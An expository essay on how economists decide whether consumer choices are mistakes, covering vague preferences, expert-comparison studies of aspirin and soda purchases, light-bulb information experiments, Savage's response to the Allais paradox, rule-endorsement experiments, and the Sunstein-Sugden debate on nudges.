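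A single want can also be vague. Thoma imagines someone who wants a tasteful flat and is shown a long row of flats, from clearly tacky to clearly tasteful, each with slightly different fixtures from the last. Replacing one ornate golden door handle never seems to turn a tacky flat into a tasteful one, so the person is indifferent between each flat and its neighbour. Yet they prefer the last flat to the first, and this combination breaks the rules of consistent preference. To obey the rules, they have to draw a line somewhere between two flats that seem equally tasteful to them.

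The diner has the same trouble if she wants a light supper. Suppose 250 grams of pasta is clearly light and 450 clearly isn't. Adding one piece of pasta never seems to turn a light helping into one that isn't. A fully informed diner would know the weight of her helping to the gram but still not know where "light" ends, because her preference doesn't set an exact limit.

Thoma (2021) had earlier defended a form of purification against Sugden. As Sugden describes it, latent preferences are those a person would reach by ideal reasoning from her current interests. Sugden replied that a person's sense of her interests may also depend on momentary cues. Thoma later reached a similar result without relying on that claim, since interests can stay the same from day to day and still be too vague to rank two flats.

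Thoma thinks that officials who wrongly believe everyone has a precise preference may correct people who aren't acting against their own interests. These officials also have to fill in whatever a person's preferences leave open, and they are likely to use their own values to do it. Thoma notes that writers on nudging tend to presume that shoppers really prefer the healthier product, even when either product would fit what a shopper wants.

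### Where the worry applies

Customers who pay more than they need to for exactly the same electricity are still making a mistake. SuperReasoner would choose the cheapest supplier wherever it came on the list, because he can rank the suppliers by price alone, without using his judgement. This depends on the products being identical. If the more expensive supplier also answered the phone faster, the customer would again have to weigh better service against a higher price.

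Correcting a plain false belief is usually safe too. In an example that Sugden borrows from the economist Douglas Bernheim, Norma chooses a yellow box because she wrongly remembers that it contains bananas. It contains pears, and if she had looked inside she would have chosen the red box, which contains apples. Sugden does not object to calling this a mistake.

Sugden does object to a harder case. Bernheim and two colleagues asked people to value pairs of investments with identical payouts, one described by its final sum and the other by its rate of return. They reasoned that if someone misunderstands compound interest and values the two differently, her valuation of the stated sum is the correct one. Sugden replies that the sum and the rate are like two languages, and neither is more correct than the other. He also doubts that untrained people value an investment by first working out what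 it will pay. Bernheim's argument seems stronger if the person does have some payout in mind. Someone who ignores compounding will think that $100 at 7 per cent grows to $310 in thirty years, when it grows to about $761. She will live on the money, so this mistake matters to her. If she never thought about the payout, Sugden's doubt is justified. Asking her what she expected to receive would help to show which case applies.

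The same choice can be settled for one person and open for another. Hausman suggests that some employees have firm views about retirement plans and will enrol or not whatever the default is, while many others make up their minds on the spot. *Permissible preference purification* (2023) sensibly concludes that economists shouldn't give up on true preferences altogether, but should find out why a person's choice varies with context before correcting it.

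When a person's reasons don't settle which option is better, a method can leave the options unranked. Bernheim and Antonio Rangel's method does this when people's choices conflict and no clear misunderstanding explains the conflict. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2023) look for a different standard in *The view from Manywhere*. They call it self-determination, and it concerns what people are aware of when they choose. In that spirit, the director could show Joe the counter arranged both ways and let him decide.

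Even a loose preference can rule out some choices. Suppose the diner, knowing everything about her pasta, would be content with any amount from 250 to 350 grams and would not prefer any of these amounts to another. Then 300 grams is no more her true preference than 320, but the 400 she takes on a large plate is still too much. If she would instead be content with anything from 280 to 420 grams, neither 300 nor 400 is a mistake, and the size of the plate only affects which acceptable amount she eats.

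## Measuring the gap between ordinary and informed choices

In 2013 the American pharmacy chain CVS sold 100 Bayer aspirin tablets for $6.29 and 100 of its own, with the same dose of the same drug, for $1.99. Some people paid the extra $4.30. Unlike Joe, they didn't have to weigh pleasure against health. By the full-information standard, they made a mistake if they would have bought the cheaper packet knowing what a pharmacist knows. Economists have tried to find out whether they would have by looking at what pharmacists buy for themselves.

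### Aspirin, salt and sugar

In *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?*, Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues (2014) used records from more than 125,000 American households that scanned their shopping for the market research company Nielsen between 2004 and 2011. They also asked the households about their occupations and had shoppers pick the active ingredients of five headache brands from a list. Shoppers got 59 per cent right on average, and pharmacists got 89 per cent.

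Pharmacists chose a national brand of headache remedy over a store's own brand 9 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for the average shopper. The 9 per cent figure probably overstates how often pharmacists think the national brand is worth the money, because shops sometimes run out of their own brand and other members of the household also buy pills. The figure was 5 per cent among pharmacists who lived alone, but there were only 22 of them.

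Pharmacists might also differ from other shoppers in where they shop, what they earn or what they get free at work. Bronnenberg and colleagues compared people who shopped at the same chain, in the same area and the same quarter, and controlled for income, age and other household characteristics. With these controls, pharmacists and doctors were 15 percentage points more likely than people outside healthcare to buy the store brand. Doctors bought more store brands than lawyers, who also have long schooling and high pay. The pattern held among health workers who were not currently employed, and so had no staff discounts. The gap shrank by more than 70 per cent when the comparison included only shoppers who knew all five ingredients and believed that store brands were just as safe, so it seems to come mostly from what health workers know and believe.

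Chefs showed a similar pattern with salt, sugar and baking soda, buying store brands 77 per cent of the time, against 60 per cent for the average shopper. The gap narrowed to 12 points with the controls. But across 241 kinds of food and drink, being a chef reduced the chance of buying a national brand by only 2 per cent on average. Most people who pay extra for a branded food are apparently choosing as an expert would.

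Knowledge doesn't easily explain why chefs were also 11 points more likely than similar shoppers to buy store-brand headache pills. Bronnenberg and colleagues suggest that some of their expertise carries over, but chefs may just be thriftier. If so, part of the gap in salt and sugar doesn't come from knowing about food. Thrift is less likely to explain why pharmacists choose store-brand headache pills, because they were not significantly more likely than other people to buy store-brand salt and sugar.

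Bronnenberg and colleagues then estimated what would happen if everyone bought headache remedies as pharmacists and doctors do. If prices stayed the same, the national brands' market share would halve and total spending would fall by 14 per cent. Shoppers would gain only 4 per cent of current spending, because the model allows a national brand to be worth something extra even to an expert, and shoppers who switched would lose that value, which accounts for the other 10 per cent. The brands' makers would lose profits equal to 19 per cent of current spending, and retailers would gain 5 per cent. If the makers then cut their prices, shoppers would gain more. These predictions depend on strong assumptions about how firms set prices, and Bronnenberg and colleagues offer them as illustrations.

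### Sugary drinks

People who buy little soda may not like it much, so economists can't treat soda drinkers the way they treat buyers of Bayer. The health risk doesn't prove that drinking soda is a mistake either, as Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky point out in *Should We Tax Sugar-Sweetened Beverages?* (2019). They want to measure an internality, a cost that people impose on themselves without properly taking it into account.

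In *Regressive Sin Taxes, with an Application to the Optimal Soda Tax*, Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky (2019) predicted how many sugary drinks each household would buy if it knew as much about nutrition as a dietitian and had perfect self-control. In October 2017 they surveyed 20,640 adults whose households recorded their shopping for Nielsen. They asked 28 questions about nutrition, such as which of several yogurts had the least sugar. Respondents averaged about 70 per cent, and the 24 dietitians and nutritionists among them averaged 92.

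To measure self-control, they asked people whether they drank sugary drinks more often than they should. "Definitely" scored 0, "not at all" scored 1, and two other answers scored in between. They also asked how much people enjoyed each kind of drink, leaving health aside, and how important staying healthy was to them.

To make the prediction, Allcott and colleagues first compared households with similar tastes, concern for health, income, education and other characteristics, to estimate how much purchases fall as knowledge and self-control scores rise. Then they calculated what each household would buy with a knowledge score of 92 per cent and a self-control score of 1. They used the dietitians' test scores as the target, not the dietitians' own shopping.

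The average household would buy 31 per cent less, or 37 per cent less if the estimate is based on what people said they drank, which includes drinks bought in restaurants. The two estimates were 37 and 48 per cent for households with incomes below $10,000, and 27 and 32 per cent for those with incomes above $100,000.

### Turning litres into money

A gap in litres doesn't tell a government how large a tax to set. Economists therefore express the bias as a price. It is the price cut that would lead a shopper with full information and self-control to buy as much as the real one does. If demand is a straight line, the calculation is a division:

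bias per litre = (actual quantity − informed quantity) ÷ (fall in quantity for each extra euro)

Suppose a shopper buys 100 litres of soda a year but would buy 70 if she were fully informed and had full self-control. Suppose also that she buys 20 litres less for each €1 increase in the price per litre. Her bias is (100 − 70) ÷ 20 = €1.50 a litre. She buys as if each litre were worth €1.50 more to her than it is, and a tax of €1.50 a litre would bring her down to 70.

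The bias also costs her €22.50 a year. The 71st litre is worth almost what she pays for it, and the 100th is worth €1.50 less than she pays. The 30 extra litres are worth 75 cents less than their price on average, and 30 × €0.75 = €22.50. A tax of €1.50 a litre would save her that loss, but she would pay 70 × €1.50 = €105 in tax. She comes out ahead only if the government returns more than €82.50 of it to her, or spends it on something she values as much.

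For real households, Allcott and colleagues did the same calculation in percentages. They used supermarket sales to estimate how people respond to prices. A chain tends to cut the price of a drink in all its stores at once, at different times from its rivals, so a sale is unlikely to be a response to local demand. A 1 per cent rise in price reduced purchases by about 1.4 per cent. In their example, if a 1 per cent price rise reduces purchases by 1.5 per cent, a bias that raises purchases by 15 per cent has the same effect as a price cut of 15 ÷ 1.5 = 10 per cent. The average bias was equivalent to a price cut of about 0.9 cents an ounce, a quarter of the average price, or about 2.1 cents when they used people's own reports of what they drank.

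To get from this bias to a tax, they made three adjustments:

- They scaled the bias up by about a fifth, to 1.1 cents, because poorer people lose most from it and the model gives more weight to a dollar in a poor household.
- They added 0.85 cents for the medical costs that drinkers pass on to other people through shared health insurance.
- They reduced the total by more than a quarter, mainly because households with incomes below $10,000 buy about twice as much per adult as those above $100,000, so the tax falls heavily on the poor.

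The estimated optimal soda tax was 1.42 cents an ounce, or about 17 cents on a standard can, and most alternative assumptions gave between 1 and 2.1 cents. The estimate falls to about 0.5 cents for a city whose residents can easily shop elsewhere, and to 0.4 cents if the government also makes the income tax optimal under the model.

### Whether experts want the same things

Both studies assume that people who know more want the same things as people who know less, once tastes and circumstances are held constant as far as possible. That could easily be false. Some people become dietitians because they care more than most about their health, and a dietitian who takes 300 grams of pasta on any plate may have a smaller appetite than the diner. If 10 of the soda drinker's 30 extra litres came from liking soda more than informed people do, her bias would be €1 a litre instead of €1.50.

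Allcott and colleagues call this assumption the key weakness of their approach. They checked it by leaving out different controls. Dropping age, race, household size and working hours made little difference, which is mildly reassuring. But knowledge and self-control appeared to matter more when they dropped tastes, income and education. A few ratings on a scale from 0 to 10 probably don't capture everything about a person's tastes, so the estimate of 31 per cent may still include some ordinary liking for soda.

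The same worry is smaller for headache pills, and it may even work in the opposite direction. If national brands are a little better, and doctors care more than other people about good medicine, then doctors should buy more of them. They buy fewer, which suggests that ordinary shoppers overrate the brands by more than the gap in purchases shows.

Allcott and colleagues defend their soda study by arguing that comparisons with pharmacists' aspirin purchases rely on the same kind of assumption. If we were certain that two aspirins were identical, we would know that paying three times as much for one is a mistake without looking at what pharmacists buy. We look because the aspirins might differ, in ingredients or reliability for example, but then we have to assume that pharmacists care about those differences as much as everyone else does. This is right, although two aspirins leave much less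 room for tastes to differ than cola and water do.

The calculation also requires a single quantity that a person would choose with full information, and some people may not have one. If a fully informed shopper would be equally content with anything from 60 to 90 litres, the formula gives a bias anywhere from €0.50 to €2 a litre.

### What people mean by "more often than I should"

A shopper who says she drinks soda more often than she should may mean that she keeps failing to cut down. Or she may be content with her habits and only repeating her doctor's advice or her idea of what respectable people drink. The method treats her as lacking self-control in both cases, and counts the resulting gap as a failure to meet her own goals.

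Heavy drinkers may also agree with the statement just because they drink a lot. Someone who drinks six cans a day knows that this is more than most guidelines allow, whether or not she has ever tried to stop. Answers would then be correlated with purchases even if nobody had a problem with self-control, and researchers using the method would wrongly attribute the correlation to poor self-control.

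Allcott and colleagues also caution that people with different incomes might understand the possible answers differently, and that some might be thinking of what they would drink if they had more money. They recalculated the tax assuming no self-control problems, which lowered it, and with the effect of self-control halved and doubled. They also used a second adult's answers in the same household to correct for careless or random answers, which considerably raised the estimated importance of self-control. That correction wouldn't help if both adults were reporting the same social norm. People's judgments of their own choices are useful evidence, but a single question using the word "should" is a weak way to collect them.

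### Knowledge that isn't worth getting

The money measure counts missing knowledge as bias even when the shopper has reasoned well from what she knows. In 1948 the economist Henry Simons wrote of the uninformed consumer's "rational disposition" to play safe by buying well-known brands. Like the doctor who gives the mild but safe drug, this consumer isn't irrational, but the money measure still shows what the missing knowledge would be worth to her.

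Closing the gap between ordinary and informed choices is often not worth much. Bronnenberg and colleagues estimate that the average household would gain $7.92 a year if it bought health products as a pharmacist or doctor does and food as a chef does. They note that a household does best to stay uninformed if learning would cost it more than that. Someone who values her free time at $16 an hour would lose by spending more than half an hour a year learning about these products. This reason for staying uninformed is weaker for aspirin alone, since CVS invites customers to compare its version with Bayer's, and a shopper who learns once that they contain the same drug can use the fact for years.

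Learning can make a person worse off. Researchers have found that painkillers sometimes work better when people believe in the brand. Suppose someone pays $4.30 more for Bayer than for store-brand aspirin, and her belief in Bayer gives her extra relief worth $6 to her. If a pharmacist convinced her that the two products were the same, she would switch, saving $4.30 but losing the $6 worth of relief. Her original belief was false, but buying Bayer left her better off, so the comparison with pharmacists would wrongly count her purchase as a loss.

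### Informing ordinary buyers

An experimenter can give ordinary buyers the missing facts and see whether they change their minds, instead of comparing different people. Allcott and Taubinsky (2015), in *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy*, did this with light bulbs. In an online experiment, they gave 1,533 Americans $10 to spend on either one compact fluorescent bulb, which uses a quarter of the electricity, or four traditional incandescent ones. People chose at 15 pairs of prices. Some then learned that eight years of light would cost $56 with incandescent bulbs and $16 with a fluorescent one, including electricity, while others read unrelated facts about bulbs. Everyone then chose again at all 15 pairs, and the experimenters carried out one of each person's choices at random, which gave people a reason to choose honestly.

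In Allcott and Taubinsky's experiment, some people read facts about light bulbs and others read unrelated facts. When both packages of bulbs cost the same, about 77 per cent of the informed group chose the fluorescent bulb, 12 percentage points more than in the other group. The information raised what people would pay for it by $2.30 on average. Each person's tastes presumably stayed the same between the rounds before and after reading, so this is better evidence of a mistake than a comparison with experts. But Allcott and Taubinsky also count people as biased if they found the facts too much trouble to look up, so the $2.30 is not a measure of bad reasoning.

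They used the results to compare two policies. A $3 subsidy on each fluorescent package would do the most good, worth about 26 cents for every package of either kind sold. A ban on incandescent bulbs would do harm worth about 44 cents a package, mostly to the roughly 4 per cent of people who had chosen incandescent bulbs at every price offered. Some of them may have disliked the fluorescent bulb's slow warm-up or the mercury in it, and calculating electricity costs correctly would not change that.

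These results hold only if the information corrected people's mistakes, and it may not have. Most people passed a quiz on the facts, but when Allcott and Taubinsky later asked how much electricity the fluorescent bulb would save, only about 30 per cent of those who had read the facts gave roughly the right figure. Many informed people also valued the two packages almost equally, which is odd if they believed that one would save them $40. They might have expected to break the bulb long before the eight years were up. If they were instead still making some other mistake, Allcott and Taubinsky calculate that the ban would do more good than harm.

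Information had less effect in real shops. When research assistants gave similar facts to customers of a large home-improvement chain, the share buying fluorescent bulbs did not rise significantly, and the experimenters could rule out an increase of much more than 5 percentage points. Customers may already have seen the facts on packaging and displays, or may have been too busy to take them in. Allcott and colleagues mention the same ambiguity about nutrition education, whose limited effects on what people drink could mean that knowledge matters little or that people soon forgot what they had learned.

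### When people make different mistakes

Dividing the gap in purchases by the slope of demand works well if everyone makes the same mistake, but it can be far off if people's mistakes differ. In Allcott and Taubinsky's light-bulb experiment, when the bulbs' prices were nearly equal, information raised sales of the fluorescent bulb by as much as a 94-cent price cut would have, so this method gives a bias of $0.94. But Allcott and Taubinsky also measured how much each person's valuation changed, and the average change among people close to switching was $2.11.

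The two figures differ because a sale shows that someone switched but not how large her mistake was. Suppose ten shoppers are each close to buying the fluorescent bulb. One needs a discount of 10 cents, another 20 cents, and so on up to a dollar. Information leads three of them to value the bulb $7 more and has no effect on the rest. The average mistake was $2.10, but a discount of 30 cents would also have persuaded three shoppers to buy, so the division gives a bias of only 30 cents. In the light-bulb experiment, using the division would have reduced the best subsidy from $3 to $1. The soda study partly avoids this problem by estimating a separate bias for each household. But two households with the same scores, prices and response to price get the same estimate, even if their mistakes differ.

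*When Do "Nudges" Increase Welfare?* (Allcott, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by some of the same economists, shows that correcting the average mistake can still leave people worse off, because a label's effect on welfare also depends on how much it changes the spread of mistakes. Suppose one shopper values soda correctly and another overrates it by €2 a litre. If each buys 20 litres less a year for every extra euro in the price per litre, the second shopper buys 40 litres too many and loses €40 a year. A frightening label then makes the first shopper underrate soda by €2 a litre and has no effect on the second. The average mistake falls from €1 a litre to zero, but each shopper now loses €40 a year.

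In a draft of the paper, Allcott, Cohen and colleagues reported this effect in experiments with fuel-economy labels on cars and health labels on sugary drinks. Both labels moved people towards the choices officials wanted, but in the model they may have made people worse off, because they made the size of people's mistakes vary more. If a tax already corrects the average mistake, a label's average effect doesn't matter, and its value depends on whether it helps the people who are most mistaken.

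With gambling, too, it is hard to separate mistakes from enjoyment. Lockwood, Allcott and Taubinsky used survey measures of bias, as in the soda study, and found that the measured biases statistically account for 43 per cent of spending on lottery tickets. This estimate has the same weakness, since people who score badly on such measures may also enjoy lottery tickets more. In their model, the big American lotteries make people better off overall, although they may harm the heaviest spenders.

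Sports betting offers a more direct measurement because the mistake is about the price itself, so nobody has to convert it into money using the slope of demand. *The Rise of Sports Betting* (2026), from Stanford IFDM, a research group on financial decisions, describes an experiment with 444 people who bet heavily. They expected to break even but lost 7.5 cents of every dollar they bet, according to Stanford IFDM's *Sports Betting's Rise and the Line Between Entertainment and Problem Gambling*. At that rate, someone who bets $1,000 a year and believes her fun is free is paying about $75 for it. If the fun is worth $100 to her, she is still better off betting than not betting at all, although she might bet less if she knew the price. Some of the bettors also wanted to bet less but found it hard, and information about the odds alone would probably not fix that.

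## Asking people whether their own choices were mistakes

Economists who compare ordinary shoppers with experts have to assume that both want the same things. They can avoid this assumption by showing a person the pattern in her own choices and asking whether she wants to change any of them. In 2010 the decision theorist Itzhak Gilboa defined behaviour as rational for a person if she doesn't want to change it after seeing an analysis of it.

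Asking a person about her choices can settle which one was a mistake, when comparing them across two contexts shows only that they differ. If a diner learns that she takes 300 grams of pasta on small plates and 400 on large ones, and says she would rather have 300 every time, then by her own judgment the larger helping was the mistake.

### Savage's second thoughts

The most famous person to revise his choices in this way is the statistician Leonard Savage. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage’s response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, tell the story. Over lunch at a conference in Paris in 1952, the economist Maurice Allais asked Savage to make two choices between imaginary gambles. Savage later published them with these prizes:

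- Gamble 1 gives $500,000 for certain. Gamble 2 gives a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000, an 89 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing.
- Gamble 3 gives an 11 per cent chance of $500,000, and otherwise nothing. Gamble 4 gives a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000, and otherwise nothing.

Savage preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, as many people do. This contradicted expected utility theory, which he was defending at the same conference. According to the theory, a rational person acts as if she gave each prize a value and picked the gamble with the highest average value. Suppose winning nothing has a value of 0, $2,500,000 has a value of 1 and $500,000 has a value of v. Preferring Gamble 1 requires v to be greater than 0.1 + 0.89v, so v must be above 0.1/0.11, or about 0.91. Preferring Gamble 4 requires 0.11v to be less than 0.1, so v must be below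 the same number.

Savage then redrew the gambles as a lottery with 100 tickets.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

If one of tickets 12 to 100 comes up, Savage's choice makes no difference to his prize in either situation. He therefore looked only at tickets 1 to 11, where the two situations are identical. Each offers $500,000 for certain or ten chances in eleven of $2,500,000. He preferred the certain $500,000, so he kept Gamble 1 and switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. He wrote that he had "corrected an error".

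Savage was relying on what he called the sure-thing principle. In his example, a businessman would buy a property if he knew the Republican would win the next election, and would also buy it if he knew the Democrat would win, so he should buy it without waiting for the result.

Savage could also have made his choices consistent by keeping Gamble 4 and switching from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2. He kept Gamble 1 because he preferred the certain prize when he looked at the table. Dietrich and colleagues found none of the usual problems with his choices over lunch: Allais had stated every prize and probability, and Savage had neither reasoned badly nor acted against his own better judgement. But Allais's wording leads people to compare a 90 per cent chance of winning nothing with an 89 per cent chance, and the difference seems trivial. In the table, the same percentage point is the difference between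 a small risk and no risk. Savage relied on the table, although he admitted that he still felt drawn to his first answers.

To explain how a preference could be an error, Savage described a man buying a car for $2,134.56 who is tempted to add a radio for $93.85 because the total hardly seems to change. Then he realises that if he already had the car, he would never spend $93.85 on a radio for it. Most of us would probably agree with his second thought, but Dietrich and colleagues point out that Savage doesn't say why it is the correct one. People can also be too sensitive to small sums considered in isolation, and the man may be making that mistake when he thinks about the radio alone.

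Savage's revision is good evidence that preferring Gamble 4 was a mistake for him, since on reflection he continued to prefer Gamble 3 even when he felt drawn to Gamble 4. Someone else could understand every step of his argument and still trust Allais's wording more.

### Whether other people agree with Savage

In 1979, Kahneman and Tversky wrote that people normally correct such inconsistencies once they notice them. Five years earlier, Tversky and the psychologist Paul Slovic had found something different when they gave 29 people a version of Allais's choices. Fifty-nine per cent answered as Savage first had, and then read Savage's argument, attributed to a fictional "Dr S". The others, who had preferred the safer gamble both times, read a defence of the Allais choices by "Dr A". When everyone reconsidered, most people in both groups kept their original answers, though Dr A's argument was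 slightly more persuasive.

That study was small and used imaginary money, but the recent replications described in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) support it. In one of them, 147 people chose for real money. The share who broke the sure-thing principle was about 41 per cent both before and after they read an argument against their choices, but many individuals changed their minds. Of the 60 people who had broken the principle, 32 obeyed it after reading Savage's argument, and 33 of the 87 who had obeyed it broke it after reading Allais's.

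If changing a choice shows that it was a mistake, then about as many people were wrong to obey the principle as were wrong to break it. That could be true, since people have different goals. But each person had read only the argument against her own choice, and some might have changed their minds again after reading a good reply.

### Choosing the rules first

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, reduced the role of outside arguments by asking people in advance which rules they wanted their choices to follow. Their 110 participants, mostly students, considered six rules about choosing between lotteries with prizes of up to $30. Participants could let a rule make a decision for them, without knowing which lotteries it would apply to, or make the decision themselves. The experimenters paid some participants according to these answers, which gave people a reason to take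 them seriously.

People chose to have the rules applied to their decisions about 85 per cent of the time. The experimenters also offered the opposite of each rule. For example, one rule was that someone who chooses A over B and B over C should choose A over C, and its opposite was that she should choose C over A. People chose the opposites only about 10 per cent of the time, so they were not simply accepting whatever they were shown.

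Participants then chose between lotteries that the experimenters had picked to tempt them into breaking the rules. They broke the rules they had chosen 30 per cent of the time and the rules they had declined 24 per cent of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Finally, each person saw every conflict between a rule she had chosen and her lottery choices. For example, she might have picked a 20 per cent chance of $10 over a 40 per cent chance of $6 and a 20 per cent chance of $7, but picked the 40 per cent chance of $6 when the 20 per cent chance of $7 was not offered. She could change her lottery choices, give up the rule, do both or leave everything as it was.

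In 468 cases where people's lottery choices conflicted with a rule they had accepted, they changed the choices to fit the rule 47 per cent of the time, gave up the rule 13 per cent of the time and left the conflict alone 37 per cent of the time. Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the changed choices as mistakes by people's own standards. The results varied widely between rules.

| Rule | Changed lottery choices to fit | Gave up the rule | Left the conflict |
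|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the same way when the same pair comes up again | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Removing an option you didn't choose shouldn't change your choice | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| If you choose A over B and B over C, choose A over C | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Changing a part that two lotteries share shouldn't change which you prefer | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Mixing two lotteries with the same third one shouldn't change which you prefer | 34% | 16% | 47% |
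| Don't choose a lottery if another gives better chances of winning more | 29% | 21% | 49% |

The last rule, dominance, was the most popular of the six, but people who broke it left nearly half of the conflicts alone. Picking a lottery with worse chances is about as clear a mistake as someone who wants money can make, so a refusal to revise is weak evidence that a choice was right. People may not have understood the explanation. Nielsen and Rehbeck note that the three rules with the fewest revisions all involve combining lotteries, which is hard to picture. People may also have been tired. In a version of the experiment where it cost $1 to keep a decision for oneself, they left 33 per cent of conflicts alone at their first opportunity and 65 per cent at their last.

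### Deference and the wording of the question

Some people who revise may only be going along with what the experimenter shows them. The opposite rules help measure this, because hardly anyone has a good reason to follow them. Nielsen and Rehbeck repeated the experiment online with 500 people, using the rule about mixing lotteries. People who had chosen the rule and then broken it changed their lottery choices to fit it in 31 per cent of conflicts. The figure was the same for people who had chosen the opposite rule and broken that. So for this rule, the revisions are not evidence that people saw their original choices as mistakes.

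Less reflective participants were more likely to change their lottery choices. Those with below-average scores on a set of trick questions changed their choices in 36 per cent of cases and gave up the rule in 17 per cent, while those with above-average scores changed their choices in 27 per cent and gave up the rule in 30 per cent. People who changed their choices made their first click after 28 seconds, compared with 41 seconds for those who gave up the rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that a quick answer may show a strong preference for the rule, but people who were deferring would also answer quickly.

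Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the laboratory data one rule at a time to see whether people revised their lottery choices more often to fit a rule than to fit its opposite. People clearly did so for only two rules, the ones about removing an option and about choosing A over C. Bayle and colleagues confirmed the result for the rule about removing an option in a new online experiment with 451 people, although the effects were smaller. Their doubts are less convincing for the rule about choosing the same way twice. People fixed 79 per cent of their conflicts with that rule, but the laboratory data contain only seven conflicts with its opposite, too few for a useful comparison.

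Herweg and colleagues asked the question differently. They left out the opposite rules, whose presence may have made the sensible ones look better, and called each rule a "choice assistant". They also let everyone revise all their answers, even people who had declined a rule at the start. Only 40 per cent of their 237 participants wanted the rule about changing a shared part, the one Allais's choices break, compared with 82 per cent in Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory.

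About a quarter of the cases were violations that Herweg and colleagues could clearly classify. In 70 per cent of these, the person kept breaking the rule and ended up rejecting it, so the researchers called the violation intentional. In the other 30 per cent, the person changed her lottery choices and endorsed the rule, so they called the violation a mistake.

This way of counting favours the conclusion that violations are intentional. If a person breaks a rule and then leaves everything alone, the violation counts as intentional if they had declined the rule and as unclear if they had accepted it. Only people who change something can count as having made a mistake, and tired people change little. When Herweg and colleagues counted only people who had accepted a rule at the start, the share of intentional violations fell by roughly 30 percentage points for each rule.

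They also found that the way lotteries are displayed can determine whether people make a choice they might want to revise. In one problem, both lotteries gave a 20 per cent chance of €30, but the first gave a 42 per cent chance of €9 and the second only 38 per cent, so the second was worse. When participants saw only a list of prizes and chances, nobody picked a worse lottery. Other participants saw which prize each number from 1 to 100 won, and could notice that on 20 of the numbers the second lottery paid €30 and the first paid nothing. Of these participants, 52 per cent chose a worse lottery at least once in two such problems, and some stood by that choice afterwards.

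Someone who would hate to see the lottery she turned down pay €30 might reasonably give up a 4% chance of winning €9, worth 36 cents on average. Someone who made the same choice because she never noticed the better chances has made a mistake. Both may give the same answer if an experimenter asks only whether they want to change their choices.

### When the verdict depends on the hour

Savage kept to his verdict on his own choice, but other people's verdicts on theirs can change with their appetite. In Read and van Leeuwen's experiment, office workers ordering a snack for the following week were more likely to choose an unhealthy one if they were hungry when they chose. Infante and colleagues explain that the researchers separately varied when workers chose the snack and when they would receive it, with each time being either after lunch or in the late afternoon.

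This design matters because hunger at the time of eating is a good reason to want a more filling snack. A worker who orders an apple for one o'clock and a Mars bar for four o'clock is not inconsistent. Hunger at the time of ordering is not a good reason, since it will have passed long before the snack arrives. The workers knew the snacks well and knew that they got hungry every afternoon, so missing facts don't explain the result. Hungry people probably imagine hunger more vividly.

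Suppose a worker orders an apple rather than a Mars bar after lunch, to be delivered at four o'clock next Tuesday. When it arrives, she wishes she had ordered the Mars bar, but after lunch on Wednesday she is glad she didn't. Whether she considers the apple a mistake depends on when we ask her.

Neither self is clearly the better judge. When full, she may underestimate how hungry she will be at four o'clock, and when hungry, she may think too little about her health. Counting the hours she spends in each state of mind doesn't help, because she probably spends most of the week not wanting a snack, and that doesn't make every snack a mistake.

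We also can't easily settle the matter by asking which choice makes her happier with her life as a whole. Infante and colleagues cite work by Schkade and Kahneman suggesting that people judge their lives partly by whatever they are thinking about at the time. A worker may judge her life differently just after reading about heart disease than just after smelling chocolate.

A cautious observer could ask her at both times and call a choice a mistake only if she rejects it at both. This test leaves many choices undecided, but favoring one of her answers over the other would rely on the observer's opinion about how much health matters.

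### "Better off, as judged by themselves"

This problem is central to a dispute between Sunstein and Sugden about nudges, such as putting the healthier food at the front of a cafeteria. In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein say they want to make people better off "as judged by themselves". In *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, Sunstein still defends this criterion and compares nudges to a GPS, which helps people get where they already want to go. He also thinks that someone who rejects a nudge may well have a good reason.

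The comparison works best when people have a clear goal. A reminder to pay a bill helps almost everyone who receives it, because hardly anyone wants to pay a late fee. Food is a harder case, and Sunstein acknowledges the objection that people may simply like brownies and fudge, in which case the nudge has no error to correct.

People often say they regret what they eat. Sugden objects that these regrets may be only wishes, rather than the judgements that Sunstein's criterion requires. Many of us wish we spoke Italian, but we have not made a mistake by spending our evenings on something else. In the same way, the diner may sincerely wish she were slimmer and still think, considering what she would have to give up, that she eats about the right amount. Her regret shows a mistake only if she judges that the pasta wasn't worth its effect on her weight. The same ambiguity affects surveys that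 ask people whether they drink soda more often than they should.

This distinction affects how we describe a policy as well as whether we approve of it. Infante and colleagues compare nudging with a parent who limits how much chocolate a two-year-old eats. The parent may be right, but the child's wish for chocolate isn't a mistake, because chocolate is pleasant and the child doesn't understand any reason to avoid it. An official who moves the cake to the back of a cafeteria may be doing something similar to adults. If he calls their wish for cake an error that they would recognise, he sounds more like a helpful assistant than a parent.

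Sunstein has suggested using evidence to settle whether people want nudges. That seems right, but the questions should mention what people would give up. It is easy to say yes to "Do you wish you ate less?" because the question leaves out any drawback. It would be better to ask a diner whether she wants the restaurant to bring her 300 grams from now on, knowing that she will sometimes leave the table wanting more. Sugden's objection has little force in her case if she says yes when she is hungry as well as when she is full. If she says yes only when she is full, he is right to doubt that she made a mistake.

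Sunstein adds that people have preferences about whether to choose at all. The diner might find it tedious to think about portions and ask the host to serve her. We should respect that request, but it doesn't show that she would have served herself badly.

### Preferences that begin with the question

Asking someone about a choice can also give her an opinion she didn't have before. One of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants said that the lotteries that conflicted with the rule were "the ones that troubled me most to choose", and that the rule had settled all of them. This person may have had no settled preference between those lotteries and been glad of a way to decide. If so, the original choices were not errors, even though it was sensible to revise them.

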